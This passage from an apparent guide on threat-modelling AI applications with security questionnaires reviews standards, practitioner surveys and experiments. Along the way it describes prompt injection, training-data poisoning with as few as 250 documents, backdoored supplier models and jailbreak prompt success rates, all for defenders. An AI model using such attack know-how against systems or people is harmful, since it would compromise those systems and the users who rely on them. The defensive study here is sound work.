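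The number of attempts matters because a clean result can still hide a fairly common failure. If a failure has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit:

p ≈ 3 / n

The assistant could therefore have a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, even though it failed on none of the team's 200 questions. At 1,000 chats a day, that could mean 15 failures a day. This estimate holds only if the test questions resemble real ones. An attacker chooses questions that are more likely to cause a failure, which is why 50 hostile attempts revealed what the 200 ordinary questions had not.

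Collecting evidence for all 50 or so answers would take weeks. The reviewer can accept some answers on trust and save her time for those where a false "yes" would do the most damage. For the shop, these are the answers about who can write to the document collection and whether one customer can see another's data.

### "Not applicable" and "don't know"

A "not applicable" answer can be wrong about the system. In the shop's review, it hid the only Critical finding. The developers weren't careless in answering this way, because Comcast's definition of data doesn't cover retrieved documents.

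A good "not applicable" answer includes the fact that makes it true. Embrace The Red lists an attacker who uploads many wrongly labelled images as a threat to the husky program. Its mitigation entry is "N/A", with the explanation that the program doesn't use people's uploads to improve the model. A reader a year later can check whether that still holds. If the developers start training on uploads, they will know which answer to change.

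"Don't know" can mean that somebody else knows, or that nobody does. The developers' answer about hardware was the first kind, because the supplier knows and the purchasing manager can ask. If the supplier refuses to say, the shop has to decide whether it can accept the uncertainty. Either way, the finding needs an owner and a date, like any other. Reviewers should also avoid treating "don't know" as a worse answer than "yes", because a team that gets extra work for admitting ignorance, and none for guessing, will guess next time.

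Reviewers can also learn from the pattern of "don't know" answers. One about hardware is normal for a team that rents its model, but ten about the same supplier suggest that the organization bought the model without looking into it.

### When the answers come from a supplier

Comcast also recommends the questionnaire for assessing new outside vendors of AI. With these vendors, the reviewer can't see the supplier's design, ask for a test with planted data, or speak in person to whoever wrote the answer, who may be a salesperson.

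The Cloud Security Alliance's first questionnaire for this purpose, from 2010, was for cloud companies. It was a set of yes-or-no questions about controls, which the Alliance expected each customer to adapt to the evidence it needed (Cloud Security Alliance, 2010). The current version for AI is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Many of its questions may still be yes-or-no, such as the Alliance's example, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", but it also has a section where the company must justify its answers and provide evidence. The questions correspond to the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which now has 247 control objectives in 18 areas (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, 2026). Companies can use the questionnaire to assess themselves or their vendors, according to the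 Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025).

GuardRail is much shorter and focuses more on how a particular application behaves. The Alliance's questionnaire is probably better for a large supplier, which can prepare one set of answers for many customers, and its request for evidence addresses the biggest weakness of a plain yes. But a supplier can only answer for its own part of the system. Even excellent answers from the company that hosts the shop's model wouldn't show that the shop feeds old chats into the prompt.

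The evidence section also doesn't solve the problem of access, because the supplier chooses which documents to send. A buyer's strongest evidence often comes from its own tests of the model through the ordinary interface. These can show how the model responds to planted instructions, but not whether the supplier deletes prompts after thirty days. The shop has to rely on an independent auditor's report or a promise in the contract for that. It can also reduce how much it needs to trust the supplier, for instance by including delivery addresses in the prompt only when the question is about a delivery.

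### What the UK code asks for

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Its 13 principles use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The third principle requires companies that develop or operate an AI system to analyse the threats to it and manage the risks. It recommends, but does not require, that their threat modelling include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs) and membership inference.

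All three named attacks concern training data. A team like the shop's, which has no training data, could read that sentence and conclude that little of it applies, although the code's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection. The implementation guide is clearer. For a chatbot built on somebody else's model, Sotiropoulos advises mapping the data flows and considering both ordinary threats and those specific to language models.

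Some other requirements go beyond GuardRail's documented process. Companies shall repeat the analysis to address risks from any new or changed setting, which would include switching the shop's assistant to a different model. Developers shall also manage the risk from functions that the application doesn't need. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a model that can interpret images when the application only uses text. The team should consider what an attacker could do by sending it an image. A question such as "What can the model do that your application doesn't use?" would cover this.

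If developers can't resolve a threat, the code requires them to tell the system's operators, who must then tell the users. The shop is both developer and operator under the code's definitions, so it would have to warn customers itself that the assistant might make promises the shop won't keep.

The code is weaker on suppliers. It requires a company to carry out due diligence on an outside provider, but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the code. Sotiropoulos suggests asking cloud and model providers for evidence. If a small organisation gets none, it can read the provider's documentation and record its conclusions on a wiki page. This is realistic for a company with three employees, but it still relies on the supplier's own claims. The code has a stricter rule for poorly documented models. An operator that uses one must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share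 that document with users. A long list of "don't know" answers about a supplier would be a good reason to apply this rule.

The code requires threat modelling but doesn't prescribe a method, so a questionnaire could be part of complying with it but isn't required. The government intended the code as the basis for an international standard. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed, with 13 principles on the same subjects. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

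### Does a list replace understanding?

Fullstory, a company whose software records and summarises how people use websites and apps, argues in *Rethinking security* that a checklist is the wrong way to start. It criticises tools and threat libraries, including PLOT4AI, for listing attacks such as poisoning and evasion without fully analysing the system under review. A team that works this way may add controls against threats it doesn't face and gain a false sense of security. Fullstory's example is prompt injection, which might be harmless if it only changes what the model says to the user who typed it, but is serious if the output updates a database or triggers an action in another system. The question "Do you have a control against prompt injection?" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

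Microsoft similarly advises teams to start with what they want to protect, and to study the system as it really works instead of the simplified version in the design documents. User safety is first on its list of things to protect. Microsoft also advises teams to decide early what the system must never do.

This is a fair criticism of the shop's review. The assistant gives advice on repairing brakes, and bad advice could injure someone even with no attacker involved. Comcast's question about the consequences of failure could have revealed this risk, but the developers were thinking about annoyed customers and the reviewer about refunds. If they had begun by listing what could hurt a customer, they would probably have thought of brakes within minutes.

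Fullstory's article includes long lists of questions about the model, data, infrastructure, unintended behaviour and harm, and it recommends Microsoft's 2019 list. But Fullstory objects to asking whether a control exists before anyone understands the system. Fullstory's engineers traced the flow of data from users to the models, interviewed the data scientists and developers, and used a tool called Wally to find which parts of the code led to calls to Google's Gemini model.

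It is therefore better to draw the diagram before using the list. In the shop's review, the arrow from the chats to the document collection exposed a false "not applicable" that a reviewer with only the form would probably have accepted. The list revealed other problems that no arrow on the diagram represents, such as a contractor leaving in March, a backup that nobody has restored and a supplier changing its model. Comcast's sequence suits this order because the ordinary threat models come first, but the README has no step for comparing the answers with them. That comparison might take an hour per application. The reviewer should also ask a developer to trace a real request through the running system, in case the diagram is out of date.

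Some tools skip the questions and generate threats directly from the diagram. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool generated 96 threats for the husky program. Embrace The Red says the tool raises issues that people forget, but that its threats are repetitive and engineers commonly complain about the noise. At five minutes each, 96 threats would take eight hours to read. The blogger chose nine machine-learning threats to build attacks for, three of which were different ways to find or make images that the model gets wrong. The blogger also brainstormed threats by hand, so the nine don't show what share of the tool's threats were useful.

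Siddhi and Coles think large organisations arguably can't do without such tools, but they don't want the tools to replace conversation between the people involved. For example, an attacker who gains read access to the husky program's model could copy it. Microsoft's scale rates model theft as Critical if the weights are confidential but Low if they are public. The blogger accepted the risk because the weights would already have been public if not for GitHub's limit on upload size. A data-flow diagram wouldn't show that, but the program's developer could explain it to a reviewer in one sentence.

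## What interviews and surveys of practitioners show

In the invented bicycle-shop review, the developers answered honestly, the reviewer had time to follow up, and every finding got an owner. Real teams may behave differently, and there seems to be no published observational study of a team using GuardRail. The nearest evidence comes from interviews and surveys about threat modelling in general and about attacks on machine learning. Most of it consists of practitioners' own accounts of their work.

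Most companies may not review the security of their AI tools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations said they had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment.

### A small company that asked for checklists

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a trial of three threat-modelling methods on a real product from a small or medium-sized company. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them, using language models for some of the steps, so it has much in common with the inbox assistant.

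The researchers applied the methods themselves and compared the threats they found with each method against OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security problems in systems built on language models. Nine of the ten categories applied to the product.

| Method | What it looks at | Categories found, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework | Data, model, environment and process | 3 |
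| ADMIn | Datasets, models and inputs | 4 |
| ThreatFinderAI, a software tool | A diagram that includes AI assets such as prompts and pre-trained models | 4 |

The first two methods sort threats by part of the system, much as GuardRail does. The one without a heading for inputs missed prompt injection, although the product reads email from outside the company. This fits the earlier suggestion that Comcast should define data as anything the model takes in. But the evidence comes from only one product, and the methods differ in other ways too.

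All three methods missed the same five categories: supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency, leaked system prompts and misinformation. The researchers used their judgement to match threats to categories and left out doubtful matches, so a more generous reader might have found fewer gaps. GuardRail, which wasn't one of the methods, might have done better on the supply chain because its baseline set covers third-party code, but it has no question about what the model is allowed to do.

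Seven members of the company's development team then read a report of the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every measure. ADMIn did worse on several. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suspect this was partly because one of its three headings is models, and the company buys its models from a supplier. GuardRail's longest group of baseline questions is also about the model, so a team like this one might find much of it irrelevant.

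The study doesn't report whether the team already used a list of security questions. When the researchers asked what would make the methods usable, team members said they wanted templates such as checklists, short training sessions, a link to the system where they track their work, and clear ownership of each task. One member said of leaks through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". These replies show that some developers want a list. The team read about the methods but never used them, so the study doesn't show whether a list would help developers find more threats.

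### Who takes part, and whether they have to

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked in security at seven organisations, each with thousands of employees. The interviews took place between August 2022 and February 2023 and covered software and infrastructure in general, with no focus on machine learning.

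The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the first contacts. Most interviewees advocated threat modelling, and the sample included no organisation that had tried it and given up, so the interviewees' complaints about it are more convincing than their praise.

A typical session included the developers, the product owner (who sets the team's priorities), an architect and a facilitator from the security team. Testers and operations staff took part less often, usually because they had no time. Two interviewees wanted to include incident responders because they know which weaknesses attackers use. Comcast's questions go to the developers, but in the Dutch organisations, whether anybody fixed the problems often depended on the product owner.

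Interviewees thought the discussion was worth more than the document it produced, because developers learned to think about what could go wrong. A developer who fills in a form alone would probably learn less, though Verreydt and colleagues didn't study that. The interviewees also doubted that teams could manage without help. One thought that developers who had seen the work done once could do all but the "last 5%", which only a security expert would notice. This supports Comcast's decision to have a threat-modelling team read the answers.

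The organisations rarely made threat modelling compulsory, except for some sensitive or important applications. Interviewees expected developers to treat a requirement as a box to tick, and one feared that they would "just not write stuff down anymore". This is a serious concern for GuardRail, whose baseline set is compulsory. However, the study didn't compare compulsory reviews with voluntary ones, so this is a prediction, made by people who preferred persuasion. If reviews are voluntary, the teams with the most to hide or the least interest in security may never ask for one.

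One interviewee had noticed that teams who learn from worked examples tend to look only for the threats in those examples, and said one might as well give such teams a checklist. A questionnaire could narrow attention in the same way.

Practitioners also often complained that design documents were missing or out of date, so sessions began with people correcting the diagram. An outdated diagram might have given the bicycle shop's reviewer no reason to question the "not applicable" answer that hid the worst flaw.

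### Which attacks practitioners had met, and which they doubted

In the 2022 survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 139 practitioners answered questions about attacks on their AI systems. Twenty-four said somebody had circumvented one of these systems. Only five of them described an attack on the machine learning itself, three by evasion and two by poisoning. The rest described ordinary problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or gave too little detail to classify.

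Even some of the five cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the practitioners weren't sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. In a much clearer poisoning case, employees of a partner company who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A team that restricts labelling to a few trusted people would still be vulnerable to this kind of sabotage.

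The practitioners also read short descriptions of several attacks and explained why each one did or didn't matter to them, and the researchers counted the reasons.

| Attack | Most common reason for concern | Most common reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It is relevant to the application (10) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14) |
| Evasion | It would harm the model's performance (11) | Outsiders can't reach the data (11) |
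| Membership inference | It would leak data (21) | It isn't relevant to how they use the model (10) |
| Model stealing | They would lose intellectual property (8) | It isn't relevant to how they use the model (13) |

Many of these doubts may be justified. A model that a hospital trains on its own clinical studies is harder to poison than a spam filter. But in five of the 49 replies explaining why evasion was irrelevant, the writers confused it with an attack on the training data, even though they had a description of evasion in front of them. Others took evasion seriously but thought of it as an ordinary fault, such as overfitting. A reviewer who saw only "not relevant" on a form couldn't tell whether the respondent had assessed the threat soundly or misunderstood it.

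The list also included an attack that the researchers made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. On average, people rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still highly concerned about it. So a team that considers a threat serious may not understand it any better than a team that dismisses it.

Practitioners who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about the real attacks and reported more safeguards. Only 29% said they knew about such attacks. The true share among practitioners may be lower, because nine people declined to take part after deciding that they knew too little or that the topic didn't concern them. The survey acknowledges that worried people may also be more likely to learn about attacks, so these results don't show that a questionnaire that teaches people about attacks will lead them to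 protect their systems.

The survey is out of date in one important respect, since prompt injection wasn't among the attacks it described. In the 2026 study, the seven developers named prompt injection among the most valuable threats the methods had found, along with poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. But they had just read a report about these threats, so their answers don't show which threats they would have thought of unprompted.

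### What researchers assumed about access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) collected factual claims, such as "nobody can reach our data", from 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They wanted to know whether the attacks in research papers would be possible against systems in use.

All of the attacks studied were possible against at least some systems, but many papers assumed attackers could do more than real systems allow. The mismatch was clearest in the number of queries an outsider could send to a model, which the table compares with the number that published attacks needed.

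| Queries | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Practitioners' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | – | – | 37% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 5% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| No limit | – | – | 16% |
| No answer | – | – | 19% |

Attacks in most of the papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of the systems had a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. A question about query limits is therefore worth asking early, because the answer usually places a system clearly in one of these two groups.

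Poisoning research had a similar problem. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Fewer than 11% of practitioners took that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider might be able to change it, and half took less than 10% or none.

Later research makes these figures less reassuring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data, or 0.025% of a collection of a million, can let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour with particular prompts. Some research suggests that the size of the model makes little difference. The report also found that sophisticated attackers could still get past defences against prompt injection about half of the time with ten attempts, so a limit of 100 queries wouldn't stop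 them. The complaint that researchers assumed attackers could do too much was fair in 2023, but a reviewer shouldn't use it to dismiss poisoning or prompt injection now.

The 2023 survey also shows how a true answer about access can mislead. About 72% of practitioners said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. Yet at least 42% of this group took some of the data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from such sources. An attacker could change public data before the company collected it. A team that reads Comcast's question about the dataset's origin carefully would notice this risk.

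Of the practitioners surveyed, 48% took a model from somebody else and trained it further. For them, asking where the model came from matters as much as asking where the data came from, because the model may contain a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The bicycle shop's developers, who rent a finished model, might not have qualified for the survey, so its figures are a poor guide to systems like theirs.

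### Whether product teams can answer

The 2023 survey was itself a 43-question security questionnaire, so it gives some idea of what practitioners can answer. About four in five respondents answered about query limits, and a similar share said how much of their data was public, but nobody checked whether the answers were true.

Grosse and colleagues dropped four other questions from their analysis, including how easily the practitioner could judge the quality of the training data and how detectable an attack would be. People answered on a scale from 1 to 100, and their replies clustered around 50, as one would expect if the questions were uninformative. The practitioners could apparently report facts about their systems more usefully than they could estimate risk. The wording or the scale may also have been at fault, which is a concern for anyone who plans to select questions by a score.

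GuardRail's baseline set also has several questions about whether the team has tested for an attack. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, indicate what many teams would answer. They interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and others, recruited through a freelancing website, who built machine-learning systems or supplied their data. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it or considered doing so, and none reported monitoring a model for attacks afterwards. Several considered machine learning and security completely separate fields.

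A team like this, if it answered honestly, would answer no to most of the testing questions. A reviewer would still learn that the team had not tested. But the developers would need help to start testing, because they lacked ready-to-use defences and learning material other than research papers, and a questionnaire can't supply either by itself.

Mink and colleagues also found that machine-learning and security teams worked in isolation from each other, and that responsibility for defending a model was often unclear. Some companies expect their supplier to defend it. One respondent in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2020 study of 28 organisations, used a hosted machine-learning service and relied on the provider for robust algorithms. Sending the questions to a named person would at least force a company to decide who should answer, though that person may not have the authority to change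 anything.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035 for two measures of that background. The p-values for a background in machine learning were 0.101 and 0.056, so the researchers reported no link. With only 12 people, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little. The larger 2022 survey, however, found that people who knew more about machine learning worried more about evasion and membership inference, though not about the other attacks.

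### Whether anyone acts on the answers

Acting on the findings was one of the weakest parts of threat modelling in the Dutch organisations. The security team followed up some severe problems, but follow-up on the rest usually depended on the development team, and nobody checked systematically. One interviewee explained, "our product owner doesn't think that's exciting enough right now". Managers rarely attended the sessions and didn't follow up consistently on the results.

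Lack of interest was only one reason flaws went unfixed. Security teams had a backlog of important applications that were already running, and by the time they reached one, some design flaws were nearly impossible to fix. Other fixes needed help from an outside host, which meant a support ticket and a long exchange of emails. Sometimes each team assumed that another would deal with the problem.

The developers in the 2026 study wanted findings to go straight into their work-tracking system, where they would be harder to forget. But one Dutch interviewee pointed out that a tool that does this automatically could open ten thousand tickets. A questionnaire with a human reviewer is less likely to cause this problem, because the reviewer can decide which answers need a ticket.

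Practitioners in the 2022 survey reported more safeguards if they had already experienced an attack, expected to become a target, or worked where models had been in use for longer. Organisation size made no detectable difference. The survey counted general measures, such as documentation and incident response plans, and did not record what had prompted them. A team with no experience of attacks would probably also do less about a reviewer's findings, but none of these studies tracked which teams fixed such findings.

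In the Netherlands, people involved in one case said that threat modelling, done while the organisation was still choosing what to buy, later prevented a ransomware attack. Penetration testers also tended to rediscover problems that teams had left unfixed. But interviewees found it very hard to show that threat modelling worked, and one called it "an article of faith".

One of them suggested checking whether a later penetration test finds problems that the threat model missed. A company that uses a questionnaire could do this with fairly little effort, because it would already have the team's written answers to compare with the tester's report.

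## What experiments show about working from a list

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether GuardRail helps people find threats. Experiments with other lists suggest that a list can help people without security training find relevant threats. But people who work from lists still miss threats and have to sort through irrelevant ones.

### Precision and recall

To score the threats people find, researchers need a reference list of those that apply, which experts usually write. Suppose experts agree that 20 threats apply to the email service, and a developer reports 12, nine of which are on the experts' list.

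precision = 9 / 12 = 75%

recall = 9 / 20 = 45%

Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are reported. A reviewer of the developer's report can spot the three false findings, but the report contains no sign of the 11 missing threats. Recall therefore matters more for a questionnaire, which is supposed to stop people forgetting things. Recall also differs from coverage, because a list may have a question about each of the 20 threats, but a developer who misunderstands half the questions will still have poor recall.

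In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen counted the correct, incorrect and missed threats when students used STRIDE. As the method requires, the students went through a checklist of concrete threats for each category of threat that could affect an element of their diagram, and discarded those that their assumptions about the system ruled out.

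The 57 participants were final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 of them, in ten teams, analysed an online publishing system for newspapers that had about 50 pages of documentation. In the third year, the other 16 analysed a similar system that already had controls on logins and permissions. Scandariato and colleagues concluded that STRIDE wasn't difficult to learn but took a fairly long time, and that the students missed many threats.

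Lack of effort probably wasn't the main reason the students missed threats, because they had chosen the course and tended to be very motivated. All of them used STRIDE, so the results don't show whether the checklists helped. The results do suggest that a detailed list isn't enough for high recall, even when people with a technical education work through it in teams.

### What a list does for non-specialists

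The evidence is better on who benefits from a list. In *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues had air-traffic professionals assess security risks. Those who weren't security experts used a catalogue of threats and controls, either general or specific to their field. Security experts used the same method without a catalogue. The non-experts identified threats and controls of the same quality as the experts.

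This is encouraging for questionnaires, because product teams also know their system better than they know security. But the experiment had no group of non-experts working without a catalogue, and such a group might have done just as well from its knowledge of air traffic. The finding also concerns the quality of the threats, so it is weaker evidence of how many each group missed. Participants rated the method easier to use without a catalogue, which matters when a company expects busy developers to fill in a list.

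In *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 experts about why people use catalogues. Some of the same researchers were involved, so this isn't a fully independent check. They found that people use catalogues to find information, to check that they haven't forgotten anything, and to describe their findings in common terms. They predicted that catalogues would mainly help novices find information and describe their findings, and mainly help experts describe their findings and check that nothing was missing. Experiments with 18 master's students and 15 air-traffic professionals partly supported the prediction for novices but not the one for experts.

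A questionnaire might therefore help the developer who fills it in more than the specialist who reads the answers. But the developer may also produce more false findings. Labunets and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices at threat analysis reached 70% to 80% precision, while security experts were almost perfect. They also warn that a badly structured catalogue can introduce security problems.

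Tailoring a list to its users may matter less than expected. In an experiment with master's students, those using a domain-specific catalogue did no better than those using a general one, though they rated the method more useful.

The closest test on an AI system used ThreatFinderAI, the tool that found four of nine threat categories in the 2026 trial at a small company. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues first had four experts analyse a platform that stores clinical data and trains models on it. The experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, found 44 threats.

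Seven other people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. Each drew a diagram using a set of 72 labelled symbols for components such as training data or a model. The tool suggested threats for every part of the diagram, and the participants decided which to keep. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. Of those four people, two had degrees in data science, one had a degree in software systems, and one was a pharmacist who had trouble identifying the parts of an AI system.

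The pharmacist's success suggests that a good library can make up for a lot of missing knowledge. But the library contained 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts' threats, so someone who accepted the whole library would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 44/96, or 46%. Von der Assen and colleagues report that participants still had to discard less relevant suggestions, but they don't give a precision for each person. The study had no group without the tool.

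The overlap between the library and the experts' list probably explains why the tool did so much better here than in the 2026 trial. The experts drew on industry reports and academic papers, and the tool's library came from the same kind of material. The 2026 trial used a separate list as its reference. A questionnaire can likewise look nearly complete when its makers test it against their own sources.

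The participants rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of about 62. A lawyer gave the lowest score, and someone with a software degree gave the highest. One of the data scientists who found every relevant threat gave it only 55, so people's opinion of a tool is a poor measure of what they find with it.

### Disagreement about what is relevant

Precision and recall depend on the reference list, and people can disagree about what belongs on it. In *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, a master's thesis from Zurich, Wäspi (2025) gave the same list of AI threats and the same two diagrams to a senior security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist. One diagram showed an application that predicts health problems from patients' data, and the other showed a bank that uses an outside AI service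 to detect anomalies. Each person chose four threats per diagram.

The four people chose different priorities even though they worked from the same list. For the health application, they named nine different threats, and the only one they all chose was inferring information about the training data from the model. For the bank, they named eight, and no threat was chosen by all four. On average, any two people shared only about two of their four choices. The limit of four explains some of this, since two people might have agreed that ten threats mattered and disagreed only about the top four.

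Wäspi used the four most frequently named threats for each diagram as the reference. This is reasonable for testing whether a tool matches common opinion, but a threat that only the security expert noticed would count as a false finding. Another four people could easily have produced a different reference.

Researchers can also test a list by comparing it with a system instead of with people's opinions. In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis from Tartu, Karagjaur (2025) reviewed 45 sources and arranged 24 kinds of attack around seven assets, including training data, input data and model parameters. Karagjaur then compared the assets with Mistral Small 3.1, an openly available language model, and scored the fit 0.93 out of 1 for completeness. Six of the seven assets were fully represented in the real system.

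The score could easily mislead readers. It measures how well the headings fit one model, but not how many of that model's real threats appear under them or whether a developer would find those threats by using the list. GuardRail's four components might also get a high score for a spam filter, even though the baseline set has no question about who can copy the filter's weights.

Karagjaur also tested one threat directly, using 100 prompts from a public collection designed to make models produce harmful text. Of the applicable prompts, 78% worked with the official safety measure switched off and 70% worked with it on. The test confirmed that the threat was real for this model, but it involved no users of the list. A team could truthfully answer that it had switched on the safety measure and still be vulnerable to most of these attacks.

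A better reference might be a system whose flaws the researchers already know. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) observes that researchers have typically validated threat-modelling methods by comparing them with people, and explores using deliberately flawed applications instead. This would make missed flaws much easier to count. The reference would still be incomplete, because a test application can have flaws its makers didn't plan. Finding a flaw in one application also doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

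### From answers to a ranking

The order in which people work can also affect what they find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared teams that considered risk from the start with teams that left it until the end. The teams that started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers found no difference in how productively or how soon the teams discovered high-priority threats, so the teams that started with risk may have found more of them simply because they worked longer.

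FRAME uses software to do the ranking. Its questionnaire, described earlier, profiles a system with one kind of attacker in mind. Of the 33 questions, 11 are about how severe each kind of harm would be. Another 18 are mostly about what the attacker could do or see and how well the system is protected, such as "How often do you retrain the model?" The last four cover the model's architecture, task, data and field. For the questions about harm and security, the software converts answers such as "Very Easy" or "Hard" into numbers between zero and one.

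To see how these become a score, suppose a spammer wants to get a message past the spam filter.

1. **Feasibility.** FRAME has a table of the conditions that each attack depends on. It multiplies their scores, then multiplies the result by how easily the attacker can reach the model. If the conditions score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and anybody can send an email, the product is 0.2.
2. **Rescaling.** FRAME takes the logarithm and adjusts it so that the least feasible attack in its table gets zero and the most feasible gets one. If the products range from 0.001 to 1, then 0.2 becomes about 0.77.
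3. **Likelihood.** FRAME looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments. If the rate is 60%, the likelihood is 0.77 × 0.6, or about 0.46.
4. **Risk.** FRAME multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by ten. If the impact is 0.8, the filter's risk score is about 3.7 out of 10.

For attacks that can happen both digitally and physically, such as fooling a camera with an altered road sign, FRAME combines the two likelihoods:

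L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

The published formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies (1 − severity) across all the harms an attack can cause, so a more severe harm would lower the result. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the intended formula is presumably one minus that product. Anyone reusing the method should check which version the software uses.

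A more serious weakness is that one answer can remove an attack from the ranking. Because FRAME multiplies the scores, a zero for any necessary condition makes the whole risk zero. For example, an owner who takes training data from public sources might wrongly answer that outsiders can't reach it. If that answer scores zero, poisoning disappears from the ranking. This is like a wrong answer to a gating question, except that the owner might not realise the question works as a gate.

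The scores are also less precise than they look. A model that rates product reviews for an online shop had a top risk score of 5.984, but the success rates behind such scores come from records that ChatGPT extracted from research papers. In a manual check of 50 records, the average accuracy was 0.8. More than half of the papers are about computer vision, so a spam filter may have no close match among them.

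*FRAME* also includes a way to update a score after a team adds a defence. If attacks succeed 30% of the time after the team retrains its model on adversarial examples, FRAME multiplies the old score by 0.3. But the old score already includes the original success rate. If that rate was 60%, the defence has halved it, but the score falls by 70%. A team could therefore overestimate how well its defence worked.

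FRAME's evaluation covered six real systems, including one that detects malware in email. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered the questions, looked at the five highest-ranked attacks, and consistently agreed that these were the most significant risks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed each ranking and filled in a rating form together. On average, they rated the rankings' overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 and the relevance of individual attacks at 8.9.

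These ratings are less impressive than they look, because agreeing with a plausible ranking is easier than producing the same one independently, and nobody ranked the threats without having seen FRAME's answer. The three specialists answered as a group, so each system got one expert opinion instead of three. They gave detailed ratings only to the top five attacks, so the results measure precision better than recall. The specialists did notice that none of the 33 questions covered how many queries an attacker could make, and they recommended adding one.

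### Language models as reviewers and respondents

A language model could help with a questionnaire by suggesting threats, rewording the questions, or answering them from a system's documents. FRAME uses ChatGPT to reword its questions. The original poisoning question was how easily somebody could compromise the training data. For the online shop, ChatGPT changed it to how easily somebody could "inject or manipulate reviews that end up in the training dataset". This is a clear improvement because it reminds the developers that customers supply the data. But the evaluation didn't compare answers to the two versions, so we don't know whether developers answer the new one more accurately.

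Wäspi extended ThreatFinderAI to work from a diagram alone. The program searches OWASP's threat descriptions for passages similar to the parts of the diagram, and a language model then explains where each threat applies. The table compares results from some search settings with the four reference threats for each diagram.

| Diagram and settings | Threats listed | Reference threats found | Precision | Recall |
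|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health application, default | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Health application, best | 5 | 4 | 80% | 100% |
| Bank, default | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Bank, shortened threat descriptions | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| Bank, best | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |

The thesis calls its main measure the "true positive rate", which usually means recall, but calculates it as precision. As a result, the settings that found only one of the bank's four threats get a perfect score. The best settings differed between the two diagrams, and Wäspi identified them by trying many on those same diagrams, so they would probably do worse on a third.

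The same four interviewees rated explanations from six language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, averaging 4.1, partly because its explanations referred to specific parts of the diagram. Three models tied at about 3.4. The worst, a very small version of DeepSeek-R1 averaging 2.1, gave false information about a threat that wasn't relevant to the system. Another model wrote that an attacker had compromised the trust boundary, which confused readers because the boundary is only a line on the diagram. Five of the six were small models that ran on one ordinary graphics card, and all six are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models. A reviewer should still check that even a well-written explanation fits the system.

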